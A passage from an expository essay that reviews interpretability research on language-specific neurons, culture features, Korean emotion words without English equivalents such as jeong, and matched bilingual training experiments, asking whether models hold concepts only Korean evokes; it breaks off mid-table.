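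If only the Korean vector works, the model has a concept that the English descriptions fail to evoke. That would support premise 3. Supporting premise 4 would also require showing that English speakers who know no Korean cannot sort the scenes from those descriptions either.

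## Neurons and features specific to a language or a culture

A model can share most of its concepts across languages and still have parts that are active for only one language, or that matter mainly for questions about one country. Researchers have found both kinds. If a model had a concept that only Korean text evokes, it would probably be in one of these parts, so it matters what they do.

### Neurons and features for one language

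In 2024 Tianyi Tang and colleagues published a method for finding language-specific neurons that much later work has built on. According to Namazifard and Galke, who also used it, researchers record how often each neuron's activation is above zero in each language. They then keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy scores, provided that each neuron is active often enough in at least one language. Changing the activity of these neurons could change the language of the model's output.

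Later researchers looked for features instead. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same 100 sentences in ten languages through two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Then they scored every feature for each language:

score = mean activation in that language − average of the mean activations in the other nine

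In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest.

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) looked for language-specific features using text in only one language at a time. It listed the features of Llama-3.1-8B that were active in every one of 100 sentences, then removed those that were also active in every one of 100 strings of random tokens. This eliminated almost the whole list, usually leaving fewer than five features per language. Many of the removed features responded to things like punctuation and spaces, so a feature that is active throughout Polish text usually has nothing to do with Polish.

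### Markers or meanings

To find out what the features do, Deng and colleagues removed the top two for a language, one layer at a time, by subtracting the part of each vector that points in a feature's direction. The model became much worse at predicting text in that language and hardly worse in the others. French was a partial exception because, in six layers of the smaller Gemma model, its second-ranked feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing it worsened predictions in both languages.

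Wong and colleagues got similar results, except that removing the English features made almost no difference. They suggest that the model's information about English is mixed up with its general concepts. Alternatively, the model may write English by default, without needing a feature to trigger it, which would fit what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

Strengthening a feature can switch the language a model writes in. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed one feature at one layer of a Gemma 2 model that was continuing an English text. The output switched to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French in up to 90% of cases, and judging by an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, the content mostly stayed the same.

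Their published example is less clear-cut. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about why artificial intelligence is important, ending at "because". In English and Japanese, the model continues with the problems that AI can solve. In Spanish, it continues with the claim that humans have an intelligence no other animal can have, and in French, with the claim that companies must prepare for a digital society. But the model picked its words partly at random, so two English continuations might have differed just as much.

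A test with mixed languages gives clearer evidence. Deng and colleagues took sentences that ended in a noun and replaced the noun with its translation. A Korean noun on its own barely activated the Spanish feature. After a few Spanish words, the same noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly and the Korean feature less strongly. The noun meant the same thing in both cases, so neither feature can be representing that meaning.

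These features are therefore language markers. However, like Andrylie and colleagues' filters, these searches would miss a feature for a rare emotion. Suppose a feature for *taptaphada* has an activation of 50 on one Korean token in a thousand and is inactive everywhere else. Its mean activation in Korean is 0.05, so it would rank far below any marker on Deng and colleagues' score. Wong and colleagues would have missed it too, because they kept only features active in every sentence.

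The autoencoders may also miss features that the model has. Most of them learned from English text only, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that they therefore capture rare features of other languages weakly or not at all. The paper compared autoencoders trained on English Wikipedia with ones trained on Wikipedia in many languages. The multilingual set gave better control over the output language of Gemma 2 9B, with smaller gains for Llama. The experiment measured control over the output, so it is only indirect evidence of missing features. But it is a good reason not to conclude much when an autoencoder trained on English finds no Korean concept.

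The same researchers found that steering worked best in layers where the languages were distinct but had a lot in common. This would be expected if the content is mostly shared and a marker selects the language.

### Causal reasoning in Chinese and English

A marker could still be important if it changed how a model reasons. In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that models absorb habits of reasoning from each language. They wrote 400 short causal chains in matching Chinese and English versions. In one chain, a toaster heats, bread toasts and an aroma spreads. They also wrote reversed versions, which in this example start with the aroma. The model had to name the final result.

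Most of Wang and colleagues' analysis concerns Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small Chinese model. Its attention was more concentrated on the cause in Chinese and more evenly spread in English. Reversing the order of cause and effect lowered its accuracy by 14 points in Chinese and by less than 3 in English. Wang and colleagues explain that Chinese speakers usually mention the cause first, so the model learned that order.

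The explanation is plausible, but the larger models do not bear it out:

| Model | Chinese, usual order | Chinese, reversed | English, usual order | English, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.2% | 76.8% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 88.5% | 81.5% | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.5% | 95.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 91.8% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 90.5% |
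| Qwen1.5-72B | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 97.0% |

The reversed order slightly raised accuracy in Chinese in the four larger Qwen models and did not lower it in two small Llama models. Wang and colleagues say that the attention patterns also appear in other models, but attention only shows which words a model takes information from, not how the model uses that information.

When the small Qwen model answered correctly in both languages, its vectors at the end of the Chinese and English chains were very similar. This similarity is better evidence for a shared representation than for two ways of reasoning. At most, the study shows that some models tend to produce a particular word order, and English can put the cause first as easily as Chinese can.

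### Subtracting language from culture

Namazifard and Galke used the entropy method to identify culture neurons and language neurons, then subtracted the language neurons from the culture neurons. They used 69 datasets covering six cultures to find the culture neurons, and Wikipedia articles to find the language neurons.

They switched off the remaining "pure" culture neurons and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose about 76% as much as when they switched off all the culture neurons, and the increase was mostly confined to the matching culture. They conclude that models store much of their information about a culture separately from its language.

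The subtraction may miss many language neurons, though. The cultural texts include slang, dialect, proverbs and polite phrases, which are rare in an encyclopedia. A neuron for informal German might hardly respond to Wikipedia, survive the subtraction and count as a neuron for German culture. Perplexity cannot show whether such neurons are for language or culture, because a model that has lost the ability to process German slang will predict these texts badly even if its knowledge of Germany is intact.

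The number of culture neurons is also uninformative, because Namazifard and Galke always kept the lowest-scoring 1%. Gemma-3-12B has 737,280 neurons of the relevant kind, so their method was bound to select about 7,373. It might have selected nearly as many for six kinds of weather report.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, could not replicate the experiment on Gemma-3-12B. About half of the culture neurons remained after the subtraction overall, but only 60 of 412 did for Danish and 80 of 477 for German. Switching off the remaining neurons had little effect on perplexity and did not significantly change the model's answers to questions about the cultures. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the original culture neurons are language neurons.

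They used a version of the model trained to follow instructions, while the original study used the base version, and other settings may have differed. They also asked the cultural questions in English, where losing a Danish-language neuron would do little harm. But until someone explains the difference in results, the 56.7% that Namazifard and Galke reported as "pure" is not a reliable estimate of how much culture is separate from language.

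### Switching off cultural knowledge

Yamamoto and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on answers, not by how often they are active. Each neuron's score on a question is its activation multiplied by how much the probability of the right answer rises per unit of activation. If the activation is 2 and each extra unit adds 0.01 to the probability, the score is 0.02, which is roughly how much the probability would fall if the activation were set to zero.

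The questions were multiple-choice items about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, such as what snack is common for preschool children in the UK. A neuron might score well because it helps with any multiple-choice test, so the researchers subtracted its score on the same answer options without the question. They also excluded neurons that were important for reading exercises in which the answer was just a country's name.

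They call the remaining neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, culture-general. They selected the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, and tested them using questions about education, family and holidays. The table shows accuracy on the test questions and on the CommonsenseQA benchmark before and after they switched the neurons off. For comparison, they also switched off the same number of random neurons.

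| Model | Culture: before | Culture: neurons off | Culture: random off | Common sense: before | Common sense: neurons off | Common sense: random off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.2% | 37.9% | 63.6% | 79.7% | 75.1% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.4% | 40.0% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 79.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0% | 35.8% | 65.5% | 81.8% | 75.2% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2% | 32.2% | 57.8% | 76.7% | 52.0% | 72.8% |
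| Phi-4 | 63.9% | 35.1% | 63.3% | 80.4% | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.0% | 35.5% | 57.6% | 79.7% | 71.9% | 78.9% |

Guessing would give 25% on the culture questions and 20% on the common-sense ones, so the models lost most of their knowledge of the cultures. They lost much less common sense, except for Llama, where the neurons clearly do more than store cultural knowledge. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, switching off these neurons did little more harm than switching off random ones.

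A follow-up test gives more direct evidence on whether models store cultural knowledge separately for each language. The researchers had found the neurons using English questions, but they also asked short questions in each country's own language. Switching off the same neurons cut Gemma-3-12B's accuracy from 51% to 43% and Llama's from 44% to 21%. Switching off random neurons cut accuracy only to 49% and 39%, respectively. Accuracy fell for all the cultures tested. If a model stored its knowledge of Korea separately for Korean and English, switching off neurons found with English questions should have had little effect on its answers in Korean. Some of these neurons may help the model recall facts of any kind, but the result is still hard to reconcile with separate storage.

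The researchers also looked for neurons specific to each of eight countries. Switching these off generally hurt answers about the target country most. In every model, switching off the South Korean neurons hurt answers about South Korea more than those about any of the other 15 countries. On average, China was the second worst affected, and North Korea, where people also speak Korean, was only sixth. So these neurons seem to hold facts about a country, not something specific to its language. The pattern was much less clear for questions about etiquette.

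The test for calling a neuron "specific" to a country was loose. The neuron had to be among the most useful 0.3% for that country, and its score there had to be at least half a standard deviation above its average for all 16 countries. If a neuron's scores followed a bell curve, it would meet the second condition for about five countries. The threshold for the culture-general neurons is easier to defend. When the researchers raised it from 1% to 2% of feed-forward neurons, Gemma-3-12B lost only another 1.5 points on the culture questions, but 3 points on common sense.

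### Olive oil, tea and Japanese government

Sparse autoencoders make it easier to see what the country-specific parts of a model respond to. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 4,334 short statements about life in 22 countries. They used mutual information to find the features most informative about which country a statement describes, and read the automatic English labels for these features.

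Many of the features were regional. One for olives and olive oil was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and one for tea was active for 18 of the 22 countries, most strongly for England, China and Turkey. Other features stood out for one country, including one for Indian cuisine and institutions and one for Japanese government. Features in the early layers tended to respond to words such as "Indian", while those in later layers covered topics such as food and politics.

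The olive oil feature helps in guessing the country because people grow more olives in some places than in others. But "olive oil" is an English phrase, and the feature was active for English sentences. The same is true of the other features, all of which the researchers found with English text.

They then used the features to steer the model. For each country, they took its average feature activity, subtracted the average for the other countries, and added the resulting vector while the model did a creative writing task. They compared the output with that of an unsteered model whose prompt included a sentence such as "I am from Thailand". Two language models judged the results. With the best setup, on Gemma-2-9B, the steered text reflected the country better in 48% of comparisons and worse in 24%. It also mentioned less familiar things about the country in 53% of cases, compared with 17%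 for the prompted text.

The results varied by country. Steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost three, while steering towards Egypt won five and lost eleven. Khanuja and colleagues infer that models often contain more information about a country than appears in their usual output, which seems right for Thailand. However, mentioning where the user comes from is a weak way to request that information, and a user who asked for a story full of uncommon Thai details might get one without steering. Either way, the model expressed its information about Thailand in English.

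### The language of the question or the country it concerns

Yamamoto and colleagues found neurons that matter in several languages. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) report nearly the opposite in *Language over Content*. They turned 50 questions about everyday culture, such as who a country's most famous football player is, into unfinished sentences. They used each one to ask about seven countries (South and North Korea, the US, the UK, Spain, Mexico and China) in the language of each, treating American and British English, for example, as separate languages.

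They used a transcoder to trace which features in Gemma 2 2B influenced each other on the way to an answer. To compare two of these graphs, they calculated:

overlap = Σ min(*a*, *b*) ÷ Σ max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the same connection in the two graphs, and a connection missing from one graph counts as zero. Identical graphs score 1.

When Cho and colleagues kept the country fixed and switched between clearly different languages, such as Korean and English, the overlap was 0.01 to 0.03. It was 0.04 to 0.60 when they changed the country but not the language, and 0.89 to 0.97 between American and British English. They conclude that the model depends heavily on language-specific paths for cultural knowledge.

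Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation. In American English, the countries with two-word names (South Korea, North Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom) overlapped with one another by 0.30 to 0.56, and those with one-word names (Spain, Mexico and China) by 0.43 to 0.54. The overlap between the two groups was only 0.15 to 0.19. By this measure, Mexico is much closer to China than to the United States, which makes little sense culturally. The measure therefore seems to respond strongly to the number of words in a sentence or their positions. A Korean and an English sentence differ much more in this respect, so they could score close to zero even if the model used the same knowledge for both.

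Counting connections also makes the overlap look smaller than counting features. If two graphs share 40% of their features, and the shared ones are spread evenly, only 16% of connections will join two shared features. The whole graph includes the first and last layers, where other researchers also find mostly language-specific features. Cho and colleagues used a small model and did not test whether changing its features changed the answer. Their figures show that the route from a Korean question to an answer differs greatly from the English route, but not that the knowledge in the middle is separate.

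### Gods that models recognise but cannot name

If a model answers a question about a culture wrongly, the information may still be inside it. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested this with 27 mythological roles, such as the sun god, in ten traditions from Greek to Finnish and Mesopotamian. They ran three tests on 18 open models:

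- A probe had to tell from the model's vectors which tradition a name belonged to. The text gave the name and the role but not the tradition. Accuracy averaged 79%, compared with 60% for a classifier that saw only the letters of the name.
- The model had to pick the right name for a tradition and role from ten options. It was right 67% of the time.
- The model had to supply the name itself. It was right 26% of the time.

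In every model, the most common outcome (51% to 76% of cases) was that the probe identified the tradition but the model gave a wrong name. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural knowledge but fail to put it into words.

The probe and the open question test different things, though. The probe has to identify the tradition from the name, whereas the open question gives the tradition and asks for the name. A model might recognise that Ukko is Finnish but be unable to produce "Ukko" when asked for the Finnish sky god. The multiple-choice test also supplies the name. Size does not remove the gap between multiple-choice and open answers, since Gemma-4-31B scored 95% with options and 43% without.

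The researchers also suggest that names from dominant traditions displace the correct ones. This happened in the multiple-choice test, where about half of the wrong answers about Roman figures were the Greek counterpart. But when a model got all five wordings of an open question wrong, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, which looks more like guessing.

They also asked the open questions in each culture's own language. In 17 of the 18 models, overall accuracy was no higher than in English, and in the other it was about one point higher. However, a model could sometimes produce a name in one language and not in the other. The correlation between failures was 0.57 for two wordings in the same language and only 0.29 across languages.

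In those cases, the model failed to recall a name. This does not show that it had a concept English cannot express, because English can state the missing fact that Ukko is the Finnish god of the sky.

### From a Korean neuron to a Korean concept

Suppose researchers find a neuron that matters only for questions about South Korea. It might help the model recall Chuseok, an autumn festival at which families honour their ancestors and eat half-moon rice cakes. This knowledge is specific to Korea, but English can express it.

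These methods are better at finding knowledge of festivals, dishes and institutions than of emotions, because they select whatever distinguishes one country from the others. They would probably miss *jeong*, which is roughly the attachment that grows between people over the years. People in Mexico also form such attachments, and English novels describe them. If a model used one representation for all of these, the studies would not classify it as Korean, even though *jeong* is the sort of concept people have in mind when they say that Korean has concepts English cannot express.

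Whether a feature counts as specific to a country also depends on which other countries are in the sample. A feature for Indian food might prove regional if the list included Pakistan and Bangladesh. Khanuja and colleagues list England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as three separate countries, so a feature for something British can't be unique to any of them. The results also depend on the choice of texts. They had added statements written by GPT-4.1 to an existing collection. When they repeated the selection without these statements, they got 4,473 features, only 888 of which were also in the full selection, although the most informative ones stayed largely the same.

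A country is a rough substitute for a culture. Grouping people by country puts a farmer in Jeolla with a banker in Seoul and leaves out a Korean family in Los Angeles. A language does not match a country either, as the different results for North and South Korea suggest.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by varying the language and the setting independently. They might write scenes in which two neighbours slowly become attached to each other, some set in Seoul and some in Leeds. They would write each scene in both Korean and English, without using the word *jeong*. For comparison, they would add scenes in which the neighbours stay strangers.

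| The feature is active for | It probably represents |
|---|---|
| All the Korean texts, whatever happens in them | The language |
| All the scenes in Seoul, in both languages | The country |
| The scenes of attachment, in both settings and both languages | A shared concept, which English can evoke |
| The scenes of attachment in Korean only, in both settings | A concept that only Korean evokes |

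Only the last result would support premise 3. Cho and colleagues came closest to this design because they varied language and country separately, but they asked about facts such as the names of football players.

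## Words with no single English equivalent

Most of the experiments described so far used words or sentences that translate easily. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps*, Jung and colleagues studied 19 Korean and 27 English emotion adjectives that EVOKE lists as having no one-word equivalent in the other language. They checked whether language models represent these "gap words" differently from adjectives that have a one-word equivalent.

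Among a model's vectors, a Korean word for "sad" should lie very close to some English word, while a Korean word with no English counterpart should be some distance from even the nearest English word.

### Distance to the nearest word

Each adjective fits naturally into both "I am X" and "I feel X". For comparison, the researchers kept 209 Korean and 235 English adjectives that have exactly one equivalent in the other language (the "ordinary words" below). They recorded each adjective's vector in the sentence "I am X" or its Korean version. They used small models from the EXAONE and Kanana families, trained only on Korean and English, so a third language could not interfere.

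The usual measure of closeness, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, has a weakness here. Some words lie near a great many others and look like good matches for everything. The researchers therefore used a corrected score:

score = 2 × cos(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)

Here *r*(*x*) is the average cosine between *x* and its ten nearest words in the other language, and *r*(*y*) is the same for *y*. Suppose a Korean word and an English word have a cosine of 0.6, and their averages are 0.5 and 0.4, respectively. The score is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. If the English word is close to many Korean words and its average is 0.55 instead, the score drops to 0.15.

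Jung and colleagues calculated these scores in 4,000 versions of the vector space for each direction of translation. The versions combined ten sets of vectors (a model plus a choice of layer), four ways of processing them, and 100 random selections of ordinary test words. For each version they computed the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen gap word has a weaker best match than a randomly chosen ordinary word. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

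The AUC was above 0.5 in 94% of the versions for Korean words and 97% for English ones, so the result does not depend on one lucky choice of settings. However, the 4,000 versions are not independent, because they all come from the same five models and the same few gap words.

The researchers then trained a classifier to use a word's scores across many versions to estimate how likely the word is to be a gap. They tested it on each word after training it on all the others. The AUC was 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English. With a cut-off of 50%, the classifier found 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones. It missed *kigomanjanghada*, which can mean "enraged" or "in one's glory" and is a gap in only one sense, and "lovesick", a compound whose parts may have caused the error.

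### False alarms and other limits

Jung and colleagues describe the classifier's precision, the share of flagged words that really are gaps, only as moderate, but their other figures imply that it is at most about a third for English and a little under 40% for Korean. The English classifier flagged 26 of the 27 gap words, and it ranked the gap word higher in 76% of all pairs of a gap word and an ordinary word. If it had wrongly flagged 20% of the 235 ordinary words, which is 47, the 26 flagged gap words would all have ranked above the 188 unflagged ordinary words, and those pairs alone would make up 77% of the total (26/27 × 0.8). It must therefore have wrongly flagged about 50 ordinary words or more. A list like that still saves a dictionary editor a lot of work, since only about one in ten of the words tested was a gap.

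The near-perfect retrieval also depends on a setting that the researchers chose after comparing results on the same words. With a weaker penalty on the classifier's complexity, the AUC stayed at 0.78 in both languages, but the classifier found fewer gap words: 13 of 19 in one and 19 of 27 in the other.

Even for ordinary words, the nearest word in the other language was the listed translation only about 42% of the time. The score therefore measures how close the nearest word is, whether or not it is the right word. A rare word could get a low score because the model learned a noisy vector for it, and the researchers did not compare gap words with ordinary words of the same frequency.

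The comparison also left out ordinary words with several English equivalents. In EVOKE, 38% of the Korean words have two or more English equivalents. *Uulhada* has six, including "gloomy", "down" and "blue". Excluding such words makes the comparison cleaner, but probably exaggerates the difference between gap words and the rest of the vocabulary.

The study also did not examine the middle layers, where other studies find the most sharing between languages. Its vectors came from the first layer, the last layer, an average of the last four layers, or a separate sentence-embedding model. A word with no single English equivalent might look isolated near the output but still share a representation with an English description in the middle layers.

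### Gaps in both directions

The models separated English gap words from ordinary words almost as well as they did Korean ones. Jung and colleagues found 38 English adjectives in EVOKE with no Korean equivalent, but only 19 Korean adjectives with no English one. If a weak best match showed that Korean gives a model thoughts it cannot have in English, then "lovesick" and "dismay" would give it thoughts it cannot have in Korean, but few people who are impressed by *jeong* would accept that about "dismay".

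The measure is also graded, while the bilingual speakers answered yes or no. Even words that have equivalents often match them only loosely. Korean *pukkŭrŏpta* covers both "shy" and "shameful", and "sad" corresponds to several Korean words, one of which implies being sad enough to cry. Words with no single English equivalent may differ from these only in degree.

The study supports the conclusion that these models' vectors carry information about whether a word has a close counterpart in the other language. This is some evidence for premise 2, since a model that had reduced every Korean gap word to its nearest English neighbour would probably not show the difference. But we would also expect a concept that English expresses in a phrase to match every single English word only weakly.

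Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, defend a stronger position. They represent a concept by the set of vectors that a word has across many sentences, and they call a pair of words unalignable if no mapping from one set to the other preserves both its centre and the arrangement of its points. Their example is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's effort. They distinguish four uses, which differ in the social relationship between the speakers, and always translating the phrase as "good job" loses those differences.

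Looking at many sentences is better than looking only at "I am X", which shows a word in one setting. However, the definition compares the Mandarin phrase with one English expression. A translator can write "you must be exhausted" to a friend and "thank you for all your work" to an employee, and can add a note about rank if it matters. Hsieh and Lian's evidence is also indirect. It includes a test of one model on 204 languages, in which translation quality varied with language family and the amount of text available. They accept that their evidence does not settle whether more data would solve the problem.

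### Comparing a word with an explanation

Jung and colleagues did not try the swap suggested earlier for *taptaphada*, which replaces a gap word with an English explanation. Matching words with definitions is an old technique. *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary* (2015) describes models that work as a reverse dictionary, returning words that fit a description. In *Semeval-2022 Task 1* (2022), participants built systems that predict a word's vector from its definition. Those systems learned the connection from examples. The swap would test whether a language model represents a word and its explanation the same way without being trained to.

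Researchers could build the experiment on EVOKE:

1. Take its 51 Korean gap words and pair each with an ordinary Korean word that is about as common, has as many tokens and has as many senses.
2. Ask bilingual writers for an English definition of every word, a few sentences long, without the word itself or any one-word equivalent. The definition of the Korean word for "sad" could not contain "sad".
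3. Ask other writers for a Korean definition of every word under the same rule.
4. Write ten short scenes for each word and make four versions of each, with the Korean word, the nearest English word, the English definition or the Korean definition in the same place.
5. Record the model's vectors at the end of each scene, in all layers, and measure how similar the other three versions are to the one with the Korean word.

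All four versions would share the rest of the scene, so they would look alike whatever the word meant. The researchers should insert definitions of unrelated words as a baseline and subtract the similarity these produce.

The ordinary words again serve as the control, and the Korean definitions show whether the problem is English or explanation in general. These invented numbers illustrate two possible results, as similarity to the original version after subtracting the baseline:

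| Replacement for the Korean word | Ordinary words | Gap words, if English evokes the concept | Gap words, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest English word | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| English definition | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Korean definition | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the third column, no single English word is a good substitute for a gap word, but a definition works as well for gap words as for ordinary ones, so the gap is only in the vocabulary. In the last column, a Korean explanation evokes the concept and an English one does not, which would support premise 3. If Korean and English definitions both scored 0.40 for gap words, the model would have something that explanations in either language fail to evoke, and English would be no worse than Korean.

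The last column would still not establish premise 4, but the researchers could give the worst cases to new writers and see whether the figure rises. They should also run the experiment in reverse, explaining English words such as "dismay" in Korean. If English words with no single Korean equivalent lose just as much in Korean, the result is not peculiar to English.

### Gap words in translation and conversation

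Whatever concepts models represent, they make mistakes with words that have no single equivalent in another language. Jung and colleagues review two studies of these mistakes. In 2022 Temuulen Khishigsuren and colleagues found that translation systems distorted the meaning of sentences more when they contained kinship terms with no equivalent in the target language. This held for all five target languages tested. In 2024 Abteen Ebrahimi and Katharina von der Wense found that when tasks involved such words, models answered questions worse from machine translations than from ideal ones. The trend was stronger for languages less like English.

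The kinship errors can be explained by missing information in the English sentence rather than a missing concept. A Korean speaker normally uses different words for an older and a younger brother, and a man's word for his older brother differs from a woman's. A translator given only "my brother called" has to guess, because the sentence doesn't specify the speaker's sex or whether the brother is older or younger. A system can therefore know what all the Korean words mean and still choose the wrong one.

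When a translator knows what is meant, readers often prefer an added explanation to a better word. Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating the Untranslatable*, collected Spanish and Japanese sentences with 13 kinds of translation problem, from puns to polite verb forms. One sentence contains *sobremesa*, the time people spend talking at the table after a meal. Bilingual readers ranked seven English versions of each sentence. On average they preferred the version with an added explanation, though they agreed with one another only moderately. Their preference doesn't show that the explanation is complete, but they could notice what it left out because they knew both languages.

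The most direct evidence comes from how models respond to Korean emotion words. Lee and colleagues tested *jeong* and *han* with four kinds of prompt and reported low scores for both. When the prompt gave only the two names, models almost never chose them. Labeling them as uniquely Korean emotions helped, and so did adding definitions. The highest score was 17.7%, for *jeong* with a Korean dictionary definition, while *han* reached 13.5%. A machine translation of the definition into English helped less.

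Several things other than a failure of English could explain this result. The English definition of *jeong* is roughly a feeling of love or affinity, which would fit "caring" just as well. Both it and the Korean definition leave out that the attachment grows over time. In written Korean, *jeong* can also mean "chisel" and *han* can also mean "one", although a list of emotions should help a model pick the right sense. The scoring was also stricter for these two emotions, because their dialogues had only one acceptable label each, while most of the others had several.

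Models did badly on this task overall. For the 32 emotions that both languages name, their average accuracy was 36.8% on English dialogues and 32.7% on Korean ones. Models were therefore perhaps half as accurate at recognising *jeong* as a typical emotion in Korean. That gap is real, but much smaller than 17.7% suggests on its own.

### Missing concept, poor output or too little text

A model might fail with *han* because it lacks the concept, because it has the concept but uses it badly when it answers, or because it was trained on too little text to connect the word with its meaning. Too little training text can also cause either of the first two problems.

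Lee and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to training data. Their best evidence is EXAONE-3.0, which its developers trained on a large Korean corpus. Korean evaluators gave its replies 3.71 out of 5 for cultural appropriateness, compared with 2.94 for a Llama model of similar size, about 2 for the Mistral and Qwen models, and 4.64 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But EXAONE was no better than Llama or Mistral at recognising the emotions in Korean dialogues, scoring 30.3% on the shared ones against their 32.2% and 33.5%. Its advantage in writing replies points more to practice in writing Korean and in how Koreans reply to one another than to concepts that the other models lack. The evaluators' instructions also counted good grammar as part of cultural appropriateness, which would favour a model that writes better Korean.

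Experiments with invented languages show that a model can fail to understand many words without lacking the concepts behind them. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models translate 21 constructed languages into English. Some of these languages borrow their words from natural languages, while others, such as Kotava, have made-up vocabularies. Adding word lists with English definitions to the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores by an average of 9.8 points for the made-up vocabularies and 5.1 for the borrowed ones, on a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. Most models cannot read the Kotava for "all human beings are born free", but they already have the idea. The English definitions supplied part of the missing link between word and meaning. Most Kotava words have English equivalents, though, so the result shows only that unfamiliar words can look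 like missing concepts.

There is also evidence that models treat emotions more like English speakers than Korean speakers do, even when answering in Korean. Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips, in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, asked people and models to rate how similar 57 emotions are to one another. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered in Korean, their ratings correlated at 0.88 with those of English speakers and only 0.75 and 0.77 with those of Korean speakers. All 57 emotions started as English words, so the study did not test Korean words that have no single English equivalent. Still, if working in Korean gave these models access to a separate set of Korean concepts, one would expect their ratings to be closer to those of Korean speakers.

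Too little text and poor output explain these failures at least as well as a missing concept. A missing concept also would not support the claim about Korean. Lee and colleagues tested *jeong* and *han* in Korean dialogues, so a model that failed because it lacked the concept would lack it in Korean too.

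## The same concept with different associations

English and Chinese both have words for a wedding dress, but most English speakers picture a white one, while red is the traditional colour for brides in China. A model could use one concept for both languages and still place it nearer to "white" or "red", depending on its training text. Unlike a gap word, "wedding dress" is easy to translate, but its associations differ between the two languages. This is reading 4 of "English cannot express it".

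English can express this difference in a sentence, so the difference does not support premise 4. It could still affect what a model writes. A model that has learned Chinese associations might dress a bride in red in an English story that never mentions China.

### Forty matched models

Existing models differ in size, tokenizer and training text as well as in language, so comparing them cannot show whether this happens. For *Double Trouble*, published in August 2026, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos therefore trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, all with the same design, tokenizer and training settings. They mainly compared models trained only on English with models trained on English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

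The training text came from a collection that Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) describe in *BabyBabelLM*. The collection approximates the language people encounter while growing up and includes conversations between adults and children, school materials, children's books and film subtitles.

Each bilingual model was trained for 1,500 steps on English and 1,500 on the other language, or about 50 million tokens of each. An English-only model can match it in the amount of English (1,500 steps) or in total training (3,000 steps), but not both, so the researchers made both comparisons. They also repeated each comparison with models that had no English documents in common.

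They tested 1,000 English words and phrases for things such as food, family, religion and clothing. They measured where each one fell on 50 contrasts they had fixed in advance, including white versus red, rice versus bread, and individualism versus collectivism.

### Rotating one model onto another

The numbers in two separately trained models are not directly comparable, because the models may have the same pattern of distances between words but rotated, like two maps of a town, one with north at the top and the other with east.

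The researchers therefore used 3,000 common English words to find the rotation *W* that brings the two models closest together. It minimises

Σ ‖*x*(A) *W* − *x*(B)‖²

where *x*(A) and *x*(B) are a word's vectors in models A and B, and the sum runs over the 3,000 words. *W* can turn or mirror the space but cannot stretch it, so the distances and angles within a model stay the same. The 1,000 test concepts play no part in choosing *W*.

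For each contrast, the researchers then took the direction from one endpoint to the other, such as from "white" to "red", and measured how far along it each concept lies. The disagreement between the models is

*D* = average over the concepts of |*x*(A) · *u*(A) − *x*(B) · *u*(B)|

where *u* is a vector of length one that points from the first endpoint to the second. Each model has its own *u*, so a change in "red" alone can shift all 1,000 concepts on that contrast.

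Two English-only models also disagree, because training starts from random numbers that depend on a setting called the seed. The researchers subtracted this ordinary variation:

Δ*D* = *D*(English-only, bilingual) − average *D* between English-only models with different seeds

Suppose each vector has two numbers. In model A, "cat" is (2, 0) and "house" is (0, 1). In model B, they are (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Rotating model A's vectors by 90 degrees, which changes (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*), makes both words match. Suppose that after this rotation, the direction from "white" to "red" runs along the first coordinate in both models, and "wedding dress" is at (1, 3) in model A and (1.5, 3) in model B. The models then differ by 0.5 along that direction. If English-only models differ by 0.3 on average, the added language accounts for the remaining 0.2.

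### How much the added language changed

The table shows the median Δ*D* over the eight languages for the vectors inside the model. The last column gives Δ*D* as a percentage of the average disagreement between two English-only models, which was 2.258 after 1,500 steps and 3.204 after 3,000.

| Matched between the two models | English documents | Median Δ*D* | Compared with seed variation |
|---|---|---|---|
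| Amount of English | Shared | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | Separate | 0.18 | 8% |
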